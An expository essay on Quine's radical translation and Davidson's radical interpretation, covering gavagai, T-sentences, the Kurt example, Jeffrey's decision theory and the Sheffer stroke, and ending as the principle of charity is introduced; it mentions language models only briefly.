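# Radical interpretation: ascribing beliefs and meanings from scratch, to speakers and to language models

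## What does an interpreter who knows nothing of the speaker's language have to go on?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker means and believes with no dictionary, no translator and no prior knowledge of the speaker's mind. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the term in 1973 and based much of his philosophy of language and mind on the idea. He took it from his mentor W. V. Quine, whose earlier version, radical translation, aims only to produce a manual that pairs the speaker's sentences with sentences of the linguist's own language. Hardly anyone faces either task in its pure form. But if an interpreter could work out meanings and beliefs from noises and surroundings, the method would show what justifies ordinary claims to understand other people, and perhaps also what meaning and belief consist in. More recently, philosophers have asked whether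 the same method could work for language models, AI systems trained to predict text.

In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Steven Gross divides Davidson's guiding question into two parts. What would somebody have to know to understand another person's speech? And what evidence could support that knowledge without assuming any facts about meaning? Quine had already made considerable progress on the second part.

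### Quine's linguist

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has studied. The linguist's only data are how the surroundings affect the speaker's senses and what the speaker then does, in speech or otherwise. The linguist has no similar-looking words to rely on, as a translator from Frisian into English does, and no equivalences worked out by earlier translators, as a translator from Hungarian does.

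A rabbit runs by and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess. Listening for more utterances will not test this guess. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that in fact mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". People utter them one at a time, so a linguist who only listens never finds out that a speaker who volunteered the sentence for "Rabbit" would also have accepted the one for "Animal". The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" with a rabbit in view, with a white dog in view and in front of an empty field, noting each time whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither.

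That presupposes knowing what agreement sounds like. Gestures are a poor guide, since they differ between cultures. Suppose the questions draw two replies, "Evet" and "Yok", and one of them is presumably "yes". Quine suggests repeating the speaker's own spontaneous remarks back to the speaker: people mostly agree with what they have just said, so the usual reply is probably "yes". The linguist can also answer the speaker's remarks with each word in turn and see which has the calmer effect. Neither test is conclusive. They yield a working hypothesis, which the linguist gives up if everything built on it goes badly. (The first test already assumes something about the speaker's beliefs, namely that they stay put for a few seconds.)

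Agreement in the presence of a rabbit is still not enough, because the rabbit may have nothing to do with it. If the sentence meant that someone is away tracking a giraffe, the speaker would agree to it all day, whether or not a rabbit was there. The linguist needs to find the circumstance that *prompts* the agreement. To test whether it is the rabbit, the linguist can ask before and after bringing one in, and see whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

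Quine turns this check into a definition. A stimulation, for him, is whatever strikes the senses over some short stretch of time; for sight, it is a changing pattern of light on the eye. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, if and only if there is some stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent if asked the sentence after receiving *s′*, and would then assent if asked again after receiving *s*. Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the stimulus meaning of the sentence is the pair of the two. Because the definition concerns what the speaker would do, it covers stimulations that never occur. The linguist can therefore only sample a stimulus meaning and extrapolate, much as a chemist infers a substance's solubility from a few samples. Quine deliberately spoke of stimulations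 rather than rabbits, because a good enough dummy rabbit would draw the same "yes". Davidson later chose to speak of the rabbit instead.

Some sentences suit this treatment far better than others. "Gavagai" is what Quine calls an occasion sentence, one that a speaker accepts or rejects only when prompted by something present, and needs a new prompt to judge again. A standing sentence, such as "The crocuses are out", can keep a speaker's assent for weeks after a single look. Even with occasion sentences, the answer can depend on what the speaker already knows as well as on what is present. Someone who saw rabbits on this spot an hour ago will say "yes" to a twitch in the grass. "Bachelor" is an extreme case. The sight of a man's face prompts a "yes" only because the speaker knows that he is unmarried, so a speaker with different acquaintances will say "yes" to different faces.

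Observation sentences lie at the other end of this scale. They are occasion sentences whose stimulus meanings stay nearly the same from speaker to speaker, so well-placed observers reliably agree about them. Quine treats this as a matter of degree. "Red" qualifies more fully than "Rabbit", and "Rabbit" much more fully than "Bachelor". He thinks stimulus meaning is a reasonable notion of meaning for sentences high on the scale, and the linguist has to begin with these sentences.

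### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages

Suppose the linguist finds that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. The linguist may then translate one *sentence* by the other, but it does not follow that the *word* "gavagai" applies to rabbits. It might apply to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or to rabbit stages, the brief slices of time that make up a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part and a stage of one, so the speaker would say "yes" and "no" on the same occasions whichever of these the word applied to. Quine adds stranger candidates, including the single scattered object made up of all rabbits.

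Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and at a temporal stage of it. The linguist could also point to the ear, then to the tail, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A "yes" would not prove that "gavagai" means a whole rabbit, because the linguist needed a translation of "is the same as" to ask the question, and that translation rests on the same sort of evidence. The native phrase may mean "belongs to the same animal as", in which case the linguist asked whether the two rabbit parts belong to the same animal, and the answer is again "yes". Similar adjustments work for stages, and for questions about whether there is one gavagai here or two. A linguist who changes the translation of the noun can compensate by changing the translation of the small words around it, so that every recorded verdict still fits.

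The linguist can work out some of a language's structure from which sentences a speaker accepts and rejects. If adding a particle to short sentences makes the speaker reject those they accepted and accept those they rejected, the linguist can translate the particle as "not". There is a comparable test for "and", but none for the expressions used to count things and to identify something as the same thing as before. In practice the linguist assumes that the speakers are enough like English speakers to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. This assumption is surely sensible, but no observation has established it.

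Quine went on to argue that rival translation manuals could also disagree about whole sentences and still fit everything speakers are disposed to say. The rabbit case alone is less drastic, because on every candidate translation the speaker who says "Gavagai" is reporting something that happens exactly when a rabbit is present.

### Meaning and belief together

A second difficulty, which Davidson put at the centre of the subject, is separating what speakers believe from what their words mean. In one of Quine's examples, a local fly unknown to the linguist keeps company with rabbits. The speakers recognise the fly from a distance by its long wings, and a glimpse of it over moving grass is enough for them to say "yes" to "Gavagai?". They may share a belief about flies and rabbits, or the fly may be part of what "Gavagai" means to them. Quine says that either description will do and that even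 a complete history of the community would not decide between them. Comparing speakers does not help, because they all know about the fly.

Quine also points out that a linguist who only matches observation sentences by their stimulus meanings has no good ground for calling any of the speaker's verdicts false. A mismatch counts against the translation, because the linguist can't say that the speaker is mistaken without already having some idea of what the sentence means.

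In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) Davidson gives the general form of the problem with an example from a quayside. A ketch sails past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, and they differ in where the smaller mast stands. Perhaps your friend means by "yawl" what everybody else means and has misjudged the mast, in which case he has a false belief. Or perhaps he uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, and his belief about the boat is true. The utterance fits both pairs:

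- "yawl" means *yawl*, and he believes that the boat is a yawl;
- "yawl" means *ketch*, and he believes that the boat is a ketch.

Davidson finds the second explanation more plausible if your friend has good eyesight and a clear view. But that judgment relies on much that you already know. You understand "look" and "handsome", you know that your friend is talking about the boat, and you can guess what he can see from where he stands. Quine's linguist starts with none of this knowledge and faces the same problem with every sentence at once. "Gavagai" may mean that a rabbit is there, but if the speaker believes that ancestors go about as rabbits, it may equally mean that an ancestor is passing.

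So the interpreter faces a circle, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter needs to know what the speaker believes to find out what a sentence means, but needs to know what the sentence means to find out what the speaker believes. Non-verbal behaviour helps somewhat with simple beliefs. A man who runs from a bull, for example, presumably thinks it is dangerous. But Davidson held that an interpreter cannot make fine distinctions between beliefs without understanding the person's speech, and nobody could tell from a person's movements alone whether he takes a boat for a ketch or a yawl.

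Davidson wants evidence that presupposes neither the speaker's beliefs nor the meanings of his sentences, and he chooses the attitude of *holding true*, which is accepting a sentence as true. Although this attitude is itself mental, an interpreter can detect it before knowing *which* truth the speaker takes the sentence to express. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* applies this to Quine's example, in which a speaker holds "Gavagai" true on Saturday at noon, when a rabbit is visible to him. He does so both because the sentence is true just when there is a rabbit in front of him and because he believes that there is one. Davidson calls holding true "the vector of two forces". The interpreter is like someone who knows that *x* + *y* = 10 and wants to find *x*. More observations of the same kind supply more equations, but each adds another unknown belief. The interpreter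 therefore has to hold one of the two quantities fixed, and Davidson proposes assuming at the outset that the speaker mostly believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position.

### What "beginning with the environment" can mean

So far the surroundings have served as clues to what a speaker means and believes. Philosophers have long disputed whether they also help determine it. Externalism is the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Internalism is the view that some or all content depends only on what is inside the thinker, and such content is called narrow. The best-known argument for externalism comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid that looks and tastes like water is not H2O but a different compound, which he calls XYZ. In 1750, when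 nobody on either planet knows the chemistry, a man on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same feelings and inner monologues. Yet "water" applies to H2O when the first man says it and to XYZ when the second does, because each uses the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around him. If Putnam is right, what goes on in the head does not settle what a word applies to, and others have drawn the same conclusion about beliefs. An internalist can reply that the two men still share a thought, roughly that the clear liquid around here quenches thirst, and that this shared thought explains why they both reach for a glass of it.

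The claim that interpretation must begin with the environment contains two claims. One is evidential and concerns what an interpreter can use first. The linguist can see the rabbit before knowing anything about the speaker's mind. The other is constitutive, meaning that it is about what makes a belief the belief it is. A belief is about rabbits partly because rabbits cause it.

Neither claim entails the other. A doctor may have to diagnose measles from a rash, but the illness is measles because of the virus that causes it. Similarly, an interpreter might have to start from the rabbit even if something in the speaker's brain gave the belief its content. Conversely, on Putnam's account of Twin Earth, the chemistry of the local liquid already helped to fix the meaning of "water" in 1750, when no interpreter could have used it as evidence. A visitor from Earth that year would have mistranslated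 the Twin Earth word as "water", with no way of discovering the mistake.

The evidence also depends on who the interpreter is. Quine deliberately excludes facts about the inside of the speaker's head, on the ground that his linguist is studying shared public usage and not one person's wiring. David Lewis (1974) instead gives his interpreter every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the masses and charges of his particles, together with his physical history and the causal dependences among the facts. As Edward Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, the interpreter may not have direct access to Karl's mental life or to the meanings of his words. With so much supplied in advance, it hardly matters which evidence the interpreter considers first. The remaining question is how the physical facts, inside Karl and around him, settle what he believes and means. This is a constitutive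 question, and the answer need not start with facts outside Karl's body.

Davidson wanted to get from the evidential claim to the constitutive one. As Kirk Ludwig describes the step, if radical interpretation represents the basic position of any speaker with respect to any other, then whatever an interpreter must assume to succeed is constitutive of the thing interpreted. This step relies on Davidson's conviction that language is public by nature, so that meaning includes nothing beyond what a suitably placed interpreter could find out. Anyone who thinks beliefs are inner states that behaviour reveals only imperfectly will reject that premise, but can still accept everything about the linguist's method.

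Jonathan Ellis makes roughly this complaint in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*. He argues that much of Davidson's philosophy starts from a view of the mind that nothing Davidson says about interpretation supports, though Ellis leaves open whether the view is true. The complaint seems fair for the rabbit and ketch examples, which show how little an interpreter can do at first without looking at what the speaker is looking at. Concluding that the speaker's beliefs get their content from those surroundings requires either an independent argument, such as Putnam's, or a defence of the premise that meaning contains nothing an interpreter could not discover. The visitor of 1750 is a problem for that premise unless being "suitably placed" can include knowing chemistry that nobody knew at the time.

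## How does Davidson's interpreter work out meanings, beliefs and desires together?

Davidson set out his method in two essays, *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974). Starting from the sentences a speaker holds true, the interpreter tries to build a theory that gives the meaning of every sentence the speaker could utter. In 1980 he added desires to what the interpreter must work out.

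### Why the interpreter needs a theory of truth

An interpreter needs more than a phrasebook, however long. Anyone who understands "The dog is asleep" and "The cat is hungry" also understands the two joined by "and", and can keep adding clauses without limit. Yet people learn their languages in a finite time. As Ludwig explains Davidson's argument, each new word or rule of grammar takes some time to learn, and no learner suddenly gains the ability to intuit what sentences mean without rules. So speakers must work out the meanings of an unlimited number of sentences from a limited stock of words and rules. In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), Davidson starts from the requirement that a theory of meaning explain how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words.

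Translation manuals also fall short because somebody could learn from a German–French one that "Es regnet" and "Il pleut" have the same meaning without knowing what either means. In *Davidson*, Lepore and Ludwig contrast Quine's translator, who finds out which expressions have the same meaning, with Davidson's interpreter, who wants to know what they mean.

Ludwig shows that the theory needs rules for combining words, and that pairing each word with an object as its meaning doesn't supply them. If you pair "Theaetetus" with the man and "flies" with the property of flying, you have a list of two items, which is not yet the claim that Theaetetus flies. If you add that putting the words side by side stands for the relation of having a property, you have a list of three items. You still need a rule for combining them, and once you have the rule you may not need the objects. For French phrases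 such as "la mère de Marie", it is enough to know that "la mère de" followed by a name refers to the mother of whoever the name refers to. The same rule covers "la mère de la mère de Marie", without specifying an object that "la mère de" stands for.

Ideally, the rules for whole sentences would yield results of the form "*s* means that *p*". But the words "means that" are hard to reason with. If a sentence means that snow is white, you can't put just any other truth in place of "snow is white". You can only put in something synonymous, and to know what is synonymous you would already need a theory of meaning for your own language. Davidson's way round this was to borrow from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. Tarski required a definition to yield, for each sentence *s* of the language, a T-sentence:

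*s* is true if and only if *p*

Here *p* is a sentence of the theorist's own language that translates *s*. The phrase "if and only if" requires only that the two sides be both true or both false, so ordinary logic can handle it. If *p* does translate *s*, anyone who knows this can replace "is true if and only if" with "means that". Tarski took translation for granted and used it to define truth, whereas Davidson takes truth as already understood and uses T-sentences to arrive at translations.

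### Deriving a T-sentence

Ludwig illustrates such a theory with a fragment of French. A version with two names, two predicates and "not" needs five axioms:

1. "Marie" refers to Mary.
2. "Jean" refers to John.
3. A name followed by "dort" is true if and only if the person named is sleeping.
4. A name followed by "aime" and another name is true if and only if the person named first loves the person named second.
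5. "Ce n'est pas le cas que" followed by a sentence is true if and only if that sentence is not true.

Take the sentence "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie". The T-sentence follows in four steps:

- By axiom 5, the sentence is true if and only if "Jean aime Marie" is not true.
- By axiom 4, "Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if the person "Jean" refers to loves the person "Marie" refers to.
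- By axioms 1 and 2, this is so if and only if John loves Mary.
- Therefore "Ce n'est pas le cas que Jean aime Marie" is true if and only if John does not love Mary.

Without the negation, this fragment has only six sentences, two with "dort" and four with "aime". But axiom 5 also applies to sentences that already begin with a negation, so the five axioms yield T-sentences for infinitely many sentences. The derivation also shows what each word contributes. If you swap the two names, the same steps show that the new sentence is true if and only if Mary does not love John.

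Real languages need more rules. "Someone is asleep" contains no name, so Tarski's method first defines which objects satisfy the unfinished sentence "*x* is asleep". It then counts "Someone is asleep" as true if at least one object does. Words such as "I" and "now" require T-sentences that mention a speaker and a time. For example, "Je suis fatigué", spoken by a man *x* at time *t*, is true if and only if *x* is tired at *t*.

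### Snow and grass

Tarski could simply stipulate that the right-hand side of a T-sentence translates the left. A radical interpreter can't, because translations are what the interpreter is looking for. Davidson therefore asks only that the T-sentences be true, which the interpreter can test. But consider this one:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

Both sides are true, so the whole statement is true, and it is obviously no guide to what the German sentence means.

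The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's replies to the objection that a theory could produce the T-sentence "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green". First, T-sentences follow from axioms about words, and the same words appear in other sentences. A theory that reaches this result by taking "Schnee" to mean grass will also make "Das ist Schnee" true when a speaker points at a lawn, but German speakers say it when they point at snow. Second, Davidson wants T-sentences to be laws, which must also hold in circumstances that have not come about. If a drought had turned all the world's grass brown, "Schnee ist weiss" would still have been true, so the T-sentence about grass is not a law.

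This rules out the grass example, but some unwanted T-sentences survive both replies. "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining and 2 + 2 = 4, and no change in the weather could distinguish this from the version without the arithmetic. Ludwig's account counts only T-sentences that follow directly from the axioms, and requires the axioms to use words that translate the speaker's words. Anyone who uses the theory to understand a speaker must therefore know that its axioms translate the speaker's words, which the theory itself does not state. A radical interpreter's only ground for believing that they do is how well the theory as a whole fits what speakers do.

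### Kurt and "Es regnet"

In the 1973 essay Davidson illustrates the evidence with a German speaker called Kurt. The reasoning goes from a single observation to a generalisation, and from there to a T-sentence:

- *Observation.* Kurt belongs to the German speech community, he holds "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and it is raining near him on Saturday at noon.
- *Generalisation.* Anyone who belongs to the German speech community holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near that person at that time.
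- *T-sentence.* "Es regnet", spoken by a German speaker at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

The observation does not mention what "Es regnet" means or what Kurt believes. By itself it supports very little, since Kurt's sentence could also be about its being noon, or Saturday, or cloudy. The interpreter therefore has to watch Kurt on dry Saturdays and wet Tuesdays, and watch other people too. The observation also mentions a German speech community, though the interpreter doesn't know at first who speaks Kurt's language. Davidson says people belong to the same speech community if the same theory of interpretation works for all of them, so the interpreter finds out who belongs while working out the theory.

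The interpreter gets from the generalisation, which is about what people *accept*, to the T-sentence, which is about what is *true*, by assuming that people who accept "Es regnet" are usually right about the weather. If Germans constantly imagined rain on dry days, the generalisation would be false, but the T-sentence might still be correct. According to Lepore and Ludwig, the interpreter infers the T-sentence only tentatively, as something that a finished theory of the language ought to entail.

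The generalisation is, strictly speaking, false of real Germans. Kurt may be in a windowless room when the rain starts, or mistake the sound of a lawn sprinkler for rain. Davidson wants the theory that fits best overall, and a theory can fit well even if it counts some of Kurt's verdicts as mistakes, especially when the mistakes are easy to explain. In later work he asks what the interpreter would be responding to in Kurt's position and with Kurt's past, which allows for cases like the windowless room from the start.

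Once the interpreter has the T-sentence, she can work out what the speaker believes. Kurt held "Es regnet" true on Saturday at noon, and the sentence means that it is raining, so Kurt believed that it was raining. Davidson summarizes this step in an essay in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) as "sentence held true plus interpretation equals belief".

### From logic to rain to everything else

Whether speakers accept "Es regnet" depends on the weather around them, but most sentences are not tied so closely to what an interpreter can observe. People accept "Seven is a prime number" whatever the circumstances, and they disagree about "The king is a just man" even when they are looking at the same king. In Davidson's 1973 essay, the interpreter works up to such sentences in three stages.

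The interpreter begins with the logical structure of the language, using as evidence patterns of inference and the sentences that nearly everybody always accepts or always rejects. Suppose Kurt and his neighbours accept "Es regnet oder es regnet nicht" whatever the weather, and that whoever accepts "Es regnet und es ist kalt" also accepts each half separately. The interpreter now has candidates for "or", "not" and "and". The word for identity should also be identifiable, since anybody who accepts sentences of the forms "*a* is *b*" and "*a* is *F*" will accept "*b* is *F*" too, nearly whatever *F* means. Davidson's interpreter tries to fit the whole of elementary logic to the language at once, with its connectives, quantifiers ("all" and "some") and identity, rather than looking for these words one by one.

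Quine held that a linguist who translates the word for identity is partly imposing English on the speaker. Davidson's interpreter imposes more than that, because a theory of truth needs axioms for names and predicates, and the interpreter must first find names and predicates in the language. Finding them does not settle whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to their undetached parts. Davidson accepted that different assignments of objects to words could produce equally good T-sentences, and he thought the choice between them was unimportant.

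The interpreter then turns to sentences that speakers accept or reject depending on what is going on around them, such as "Es regnet", "Das ist Schnee" and "Das ist weiss". Words like "das" and the present tense connect the rest of the sentence with particular objects and moments. Using the logical structure already worked out, the interpreter gets axioms for "Schnee" and "weiss" from the last two sentences, and these axioms yield a T-sentence for "Schnee ist weiss". Speakers accept "Schnee ist weiss" in summer and winter alike, so the interpreter could not learn what it is about just by watching when they accept it.

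That leaves the sentences on which speakers disagree, or whose acceptance has no regular connection with their surroundings. The interpreter works out what these mean from their links with sentences already interpreted, above all from which sentences speakers treat as evidence for others. Davidson gives an example in *What Thought Requires* (2001). A learner looks at a bull and says, "That's a cow." Either she has the concept of a cow and has made a mistake, or she is correctly applying a broader concept that includes bulls. The interpreter can't tell which from her use of this one sentence, but other sentences can help. Suppose she accepts "That's an udder" in front of cows and usually rejects it in front of bulls. If she takes back "That's a cow" when she notices that the animal has no udder, she had probably made a mistake. If she notices and still calls it a cow, she probably uses "cow"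 for both sexes.

Holding a sentence true is all-or-nothing, however, while evidence comes in degrees. A missing udder may make the learner less sure without changing her verdict, and an interpreter who records only whether she accepts or rejects a sentence will miss this. Davidson came to think that a theory of meaning needs degrees of belief, so that the interpreter can see how a change in a speaker's confidence in one sentence changes her confidence in others. Decision theory already had a way to measure degrees of belief, which nobody can observe directly.

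### What decision theory adds

A person's choice depends on how much they want each outcome and how likely they think it is, so the choice alone doesn't reveal either one. Davidson's 1974 essay compares this with the interpreter's problem of separating meaning from belief. The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had solved the problem of separating desire from belief in the 1920s.

Ramsey's solution begins with finding an event that the person considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose Kurt would rather have a horse than a cow, and doesn't care how a certain coin lands apart from what he wins by it. The experimenter offers him two gambles. In one he gets the horse for heads and the cow for tails, and in the other he gets the cow for heads and the horse for tails. If he is indifferent between the gambles, he must consider heads and tails equally likely, because otherwise he would choose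 the gamble with the better chance of the horse. The experimenter now knows that Kurt gives heads a probability of one half, without having measured how much he wants anything. The experimenter can then use the coin to measure his desires. If Kurt is indifferent between a mule for certain and a toss of the coin for the horse or the cow, he values the mule exactly halfway between the two. Once the experimenter has a scale of desires, Kurt's choices among gambles on other events show how likely he considers those events.

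This only works if the experimenter can tell Kurt what the gambles are. In ordinary tests of decision theory, experimenters describe the options in words and assume that the subject understands the descriptions as they do. Researchers make the same assumption when they try to measure a language model's preferences by having it choose between described outcomes. A radical interpreter can't assume this. The interpreter needs a theory of meaning to apply decision theory, but also needs the degrees of belief that decision theory supplies to build a theory of meaning. Davidson concluded that an interpreter must construct both theories together from the same evidence.

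In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action* (1980), Davidson proposes that this evidence should be a speaker's preference for one sentence to be true rather than another. Kurt, for example, would rather have "Der Kaffee ist fertig" be true than "Mein Fuss tut weh". An interpreter could discover this preference without knowing that the sentences are about coffee and a sore foot. But the preference depends on what Kurt means by the sentences, how much he values the situations they describe, and what he thinks is likely to be the case if they are true.

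Ramsey's gambles are no use at this point, because an interpreter can't recognise that Kurt is considering "a horse if heads, a cow if tails" until much of his language is already clear. Davidson therefore turns to the version of decision theory in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965), which has no separate category of gambles. In Jeffrey's theory, to want a sentence to be true is already to take a gamble on whatever else would be true along with it. If two sentences *S* and *T* cannot both be true, the desirability of "*S* or *T*" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how probable each is:

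des(*S* or *T*) = [P(*S*) × des(*S*) + P(*T*) × des(*T*)] / [P(*S*) + P(*T*)]

Davidson's example is the sentence "The agent bets one dollar". Suppose the agent believes that a bet pays five dollars if the next card is a club and nothing otherwise. If the chance of a club is one in four and desirability equals the net gain in dollars, the sentence's desirability is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.25.

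Now let *T* be the negation of *S*. One of the two is certain to be true, so the probabilities add up to 1 and the bottom of the fraction disappears. "*S* or not-*S*" is a tautology, a sentence that is true whatever happens. Nobody has any reason to be pleased or sorry about a tautology, so Jeffrey sets its desirability at 0:

P(*S*) × des(*S*) + [1 − P(*S*)] × des(not-*S*) = 0

Solving for the probability gives:

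P(*S*) = 1 / (1 − des(*S*)/des(not-*S*))

Suppose that des(*S*) = 3 and des(not-*S*) = −1. Then P(*S*) = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The good outcome is three times as far from 0 as the bad one, so the two balance only if the bad one is three times as likely. If a second sentence is just as desirable as *S* but its negation has a desirability of −3, its probability is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. When a speaker likes two sentences equally and likes both better than a tautology, the speaker considers the one with the less desirable negation more probable. The interpreter can make that comparison from preferences alone. Given enough sentences to compare, the interpreter can use such orderings to construct numerical scales.

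The scales are not quite unique. If the tautology stays at 0 but the desirabilities 3 and −1 become 1.875 and −1.25, the formula gives *S* a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.25. The interpreter can adjust every other number in the same way, dividing each desirability *d* by 1 + 0.2*d* and multiplying the matching probability by that amount. All the speaker's preferences then stay the same, provided that no sentence had a desirability of −5 or lower. So the same preferences may fit a speaker who gives *S* a probability of 0.25 and a speaker who gives it 0.4. Davidson was content with this. He had long accepted that an interpreter can change the meanings ascribed to a speaker, within limits, by changing the beliefs to match, and he saw the same sort of freedom here.

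### Finding "not" in a pattern of preferences

To use Jeffrey's formula, the interpreter must know which of the speaker's sentences is the negation of which. Jeffrey did not have this problem because his theory deals with propositions, which are in effect sentences whose meanings are already known, whereas Davidson's interpreter has to find the negations among uninterpreted sentences.

The formula gives a probability between 0 and 1 only if des(*S*) and des(not-*S*) are on opposite sides of 0, which is the desirability of a tautology. So a consistent speaker can't prefer both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, or rank both below it. For example, rain and no rain can't both leave someone better off, because together they cover every possibility and leave no worse outcome to compare them with.

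Davidson applies this to a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". Logicians can define all the other truth-functional connectives from it. "*S*|*S*" means that *S* and *S* are not both true, which is just "not-*S*". For any sentence *V*, "*V*|(*V*|*V*)" means that *V* and not-*V* are not both true, a tautology.

Suppose the interpreter comes across an expression, ∗, that joins any two sentences into a longer one whose truth or falsity depends only on that of its parts. The interpreter forms *S*∗*S* and, with *V* standing for some compound *T*∗*U*, the longer sentence *V*∗(*V*∗*V*). The interpreter then checks whether the speaker always ranks *S* and *S*∗*S* on opposite sides of *V*∗(*V*∗*V*), or level with it. Davidson adds that *S*∗*S* must not have the same desirability for every *S*, since otherwise ∗ might produce a tautology whatever it joins. If the speaker's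 preferences meet both conditions for all sentences, ∗ must mean "not both".

Other candidate meanings for ∗ fail. If ∗ meant "and" or "or", *S*∗*S* would be equivalent to *S*, and the speaker would always rank it on the same side as *S*. "Neither … nor" avoids this problem, because "neither *S* nor *S*" is equivalent to "not-*S*". But then *V*∗(*V*∗*V*) would be a contradiction, and Jeffrey's theory assigns contradictions no desirability, since nobody can choose to make one true.

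Once the interpreter has found the stroke, they can identify "not" as whatever expression turns each sentence *S* into one exactly as desirable as *S*|*S*. The other connectives can be defined using the stroke. Jeffrey's methods then give a probability and a desirability for every sentence. At this point the interpreter might know that Kurt gives a sentence a probability of 0.25 and would be delighted if it were true, without knowing what the sentence is about.

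The remaining steps resemble the stages of the 1973 essay, but with degrees of belief instead of simple acceptance. The interpreter identifies the quantifiers and identity from patterns among the probabilities, and then has to look at the speaker's surroundings. If Kurt regularly gives "Der Kaffee ist fertig" a high probability when the coffee is ready and a low one when it isn't, the interpreter tries out the corresponding T-sentence. To interpret more theoretical words, the interpreter uses conditional probabilities, that is, how likely the speaker considers one sentence given another. If Kurt becomes much more confident of "This is an acid" when he accepts "The litmus paper has turned red", that is a clue to what he means by "acid". The interpreter already has desirabilities for all the sentences, so finding out what they mean is also a way of finding out what Kurt wants.

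This procedure is unworkable in practice, and Davidson says he did not intend it to describe how people come to understand one another. The test for the stroke covers every sentence of the language, and it requires speakers to find logically equivalent sentences equally desirable, though few people could even recognise *V*∗(*V*∗*V*) as a tautology. Davidson claims that meanings, beliefs and desires can all be recovered, in principle, from one simple kind of evidence that presupposes none of them. The construction largely supports this claim for an idealised speaker, although the part that deals with connectives and probabilities is far more exact than the part that deals with coffee and acids. In experiments, real people rarely conform perfectly to decision theory. Davidson thought that the experiments did not show many absurd departures from it either, and that everyone relies on the theory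 being roughly true, for example when they expect that people will seldom risk their lives for a small reward.

### Can the interpreter recognise holding true?

Holding a sentence true is itself a state of mind. Kurt might say "Es regnet" as a joke, on a stage, to keep a visitor indoors or to practise his vowels. An interpreter who wants to use the remark as evidence has to rule these out, and this seems to require knowing Kurt's intentions, which were supposed to come out at the end of the process. Davidson concedes a good deal of this. In the 1980 essay he says that nobody can have a reason to think that a speaker assents to a sentence without assuming a lot about the speaker's intentions, purposes or values. That was one of his reasons for bringing preferences into the evidence. (Lewis avoids the difficulty by starting from physical facts.)

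Davidson denies that the method is therefore circular. Holding true is a single attitude, the same for every sentence, whereas beliefs and intentions differ in endless ways according to their content. If a theory started instead from Kurt's intention to make his hearer believe that it is raining, the interpreter would already have to tell thoughts about rain from other thoughts, which is as hard as finding out what "Es regnet" means. Preferring true has the same advantage. It relates a person to two sentences, and an interpreter can record it without saying what the sentences or the person's thoughts are about.

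The interpreter still needs some way of telling when a speaker has this attitude. In *What Thought Requires* Davidson replies that the interpreter would discover a wrong test, because the theory built on it "will yield nothing intelligible". He compares this with measuring length, which assumes that if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first is longer than the third. A procedure for comparing rods that kept breaking this rule would not be measuring length. An interpreter who mistook loudness for preference would soon find the speaker ranking both a sentence and its negation above a tautology, and would have to look for a better sign of preference.

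But there is at least one mistake that the formal pattern could not expose. Suppose that whenever Kurt would rather have one sentence true than another, the interpreter records the opposite. Every desirability then changes sign. Jeffrey's averaging rule still holds, and since the formula for probability uses only the ratio of two desirabilities, 3 and −1 give the same answer as −3 and 1. The test for the Sheffer stroke also gives the same result, because it requires only that *S* and *S*∗*S* fall on opposite sides of zero. The interpreter would get Kurt's beliefs and meanings right but all his desires wrong. The interpreter could discover the error only because Kurt seemed to want a sore foot and cold coffee, yet went to the doctor and reheated the pot. To notice this, the interpreter would need some idea of what people usually want and how wanting something leads them to act.

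## How much truth and consistency must the interpreter assume?

An interpreter who has recorded Kurt's preferences backwards can find the mistake only by assuming that Kurt wants roughly what other people want. Ascribing beliefs to him similarly requires assuming that what he accepts is mostly true and consistent. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Some treat it as good advice for translators, but Davidson thought that a creature that did not fit the principle would have no beliefs at all.

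### Wilson's "Caesar" and Quine's translator

Neil Wilson gave the principle its name in *Substances without Substrata* (1959). He imagines that a man called Charles has made five statements about somebody he calls "Caesar":

1. Caesar conquered Gaul.
2. Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
3. Caesar died at the hands of assassins on 15 March.
4. Caesar could not resist using the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar).
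5. Caesar was married to Boudica.

Suppose we know no Roman history but understand everything in these sentences except the name. Wilson suggests finding out whom Charles means by counting how many of the five statements would be true of each individual in the universe. Four are true of Julius Caesar, and one is true of Prasutagus, a British king and Boudica's husband. The name therefore refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles is mistaken about the marriage.

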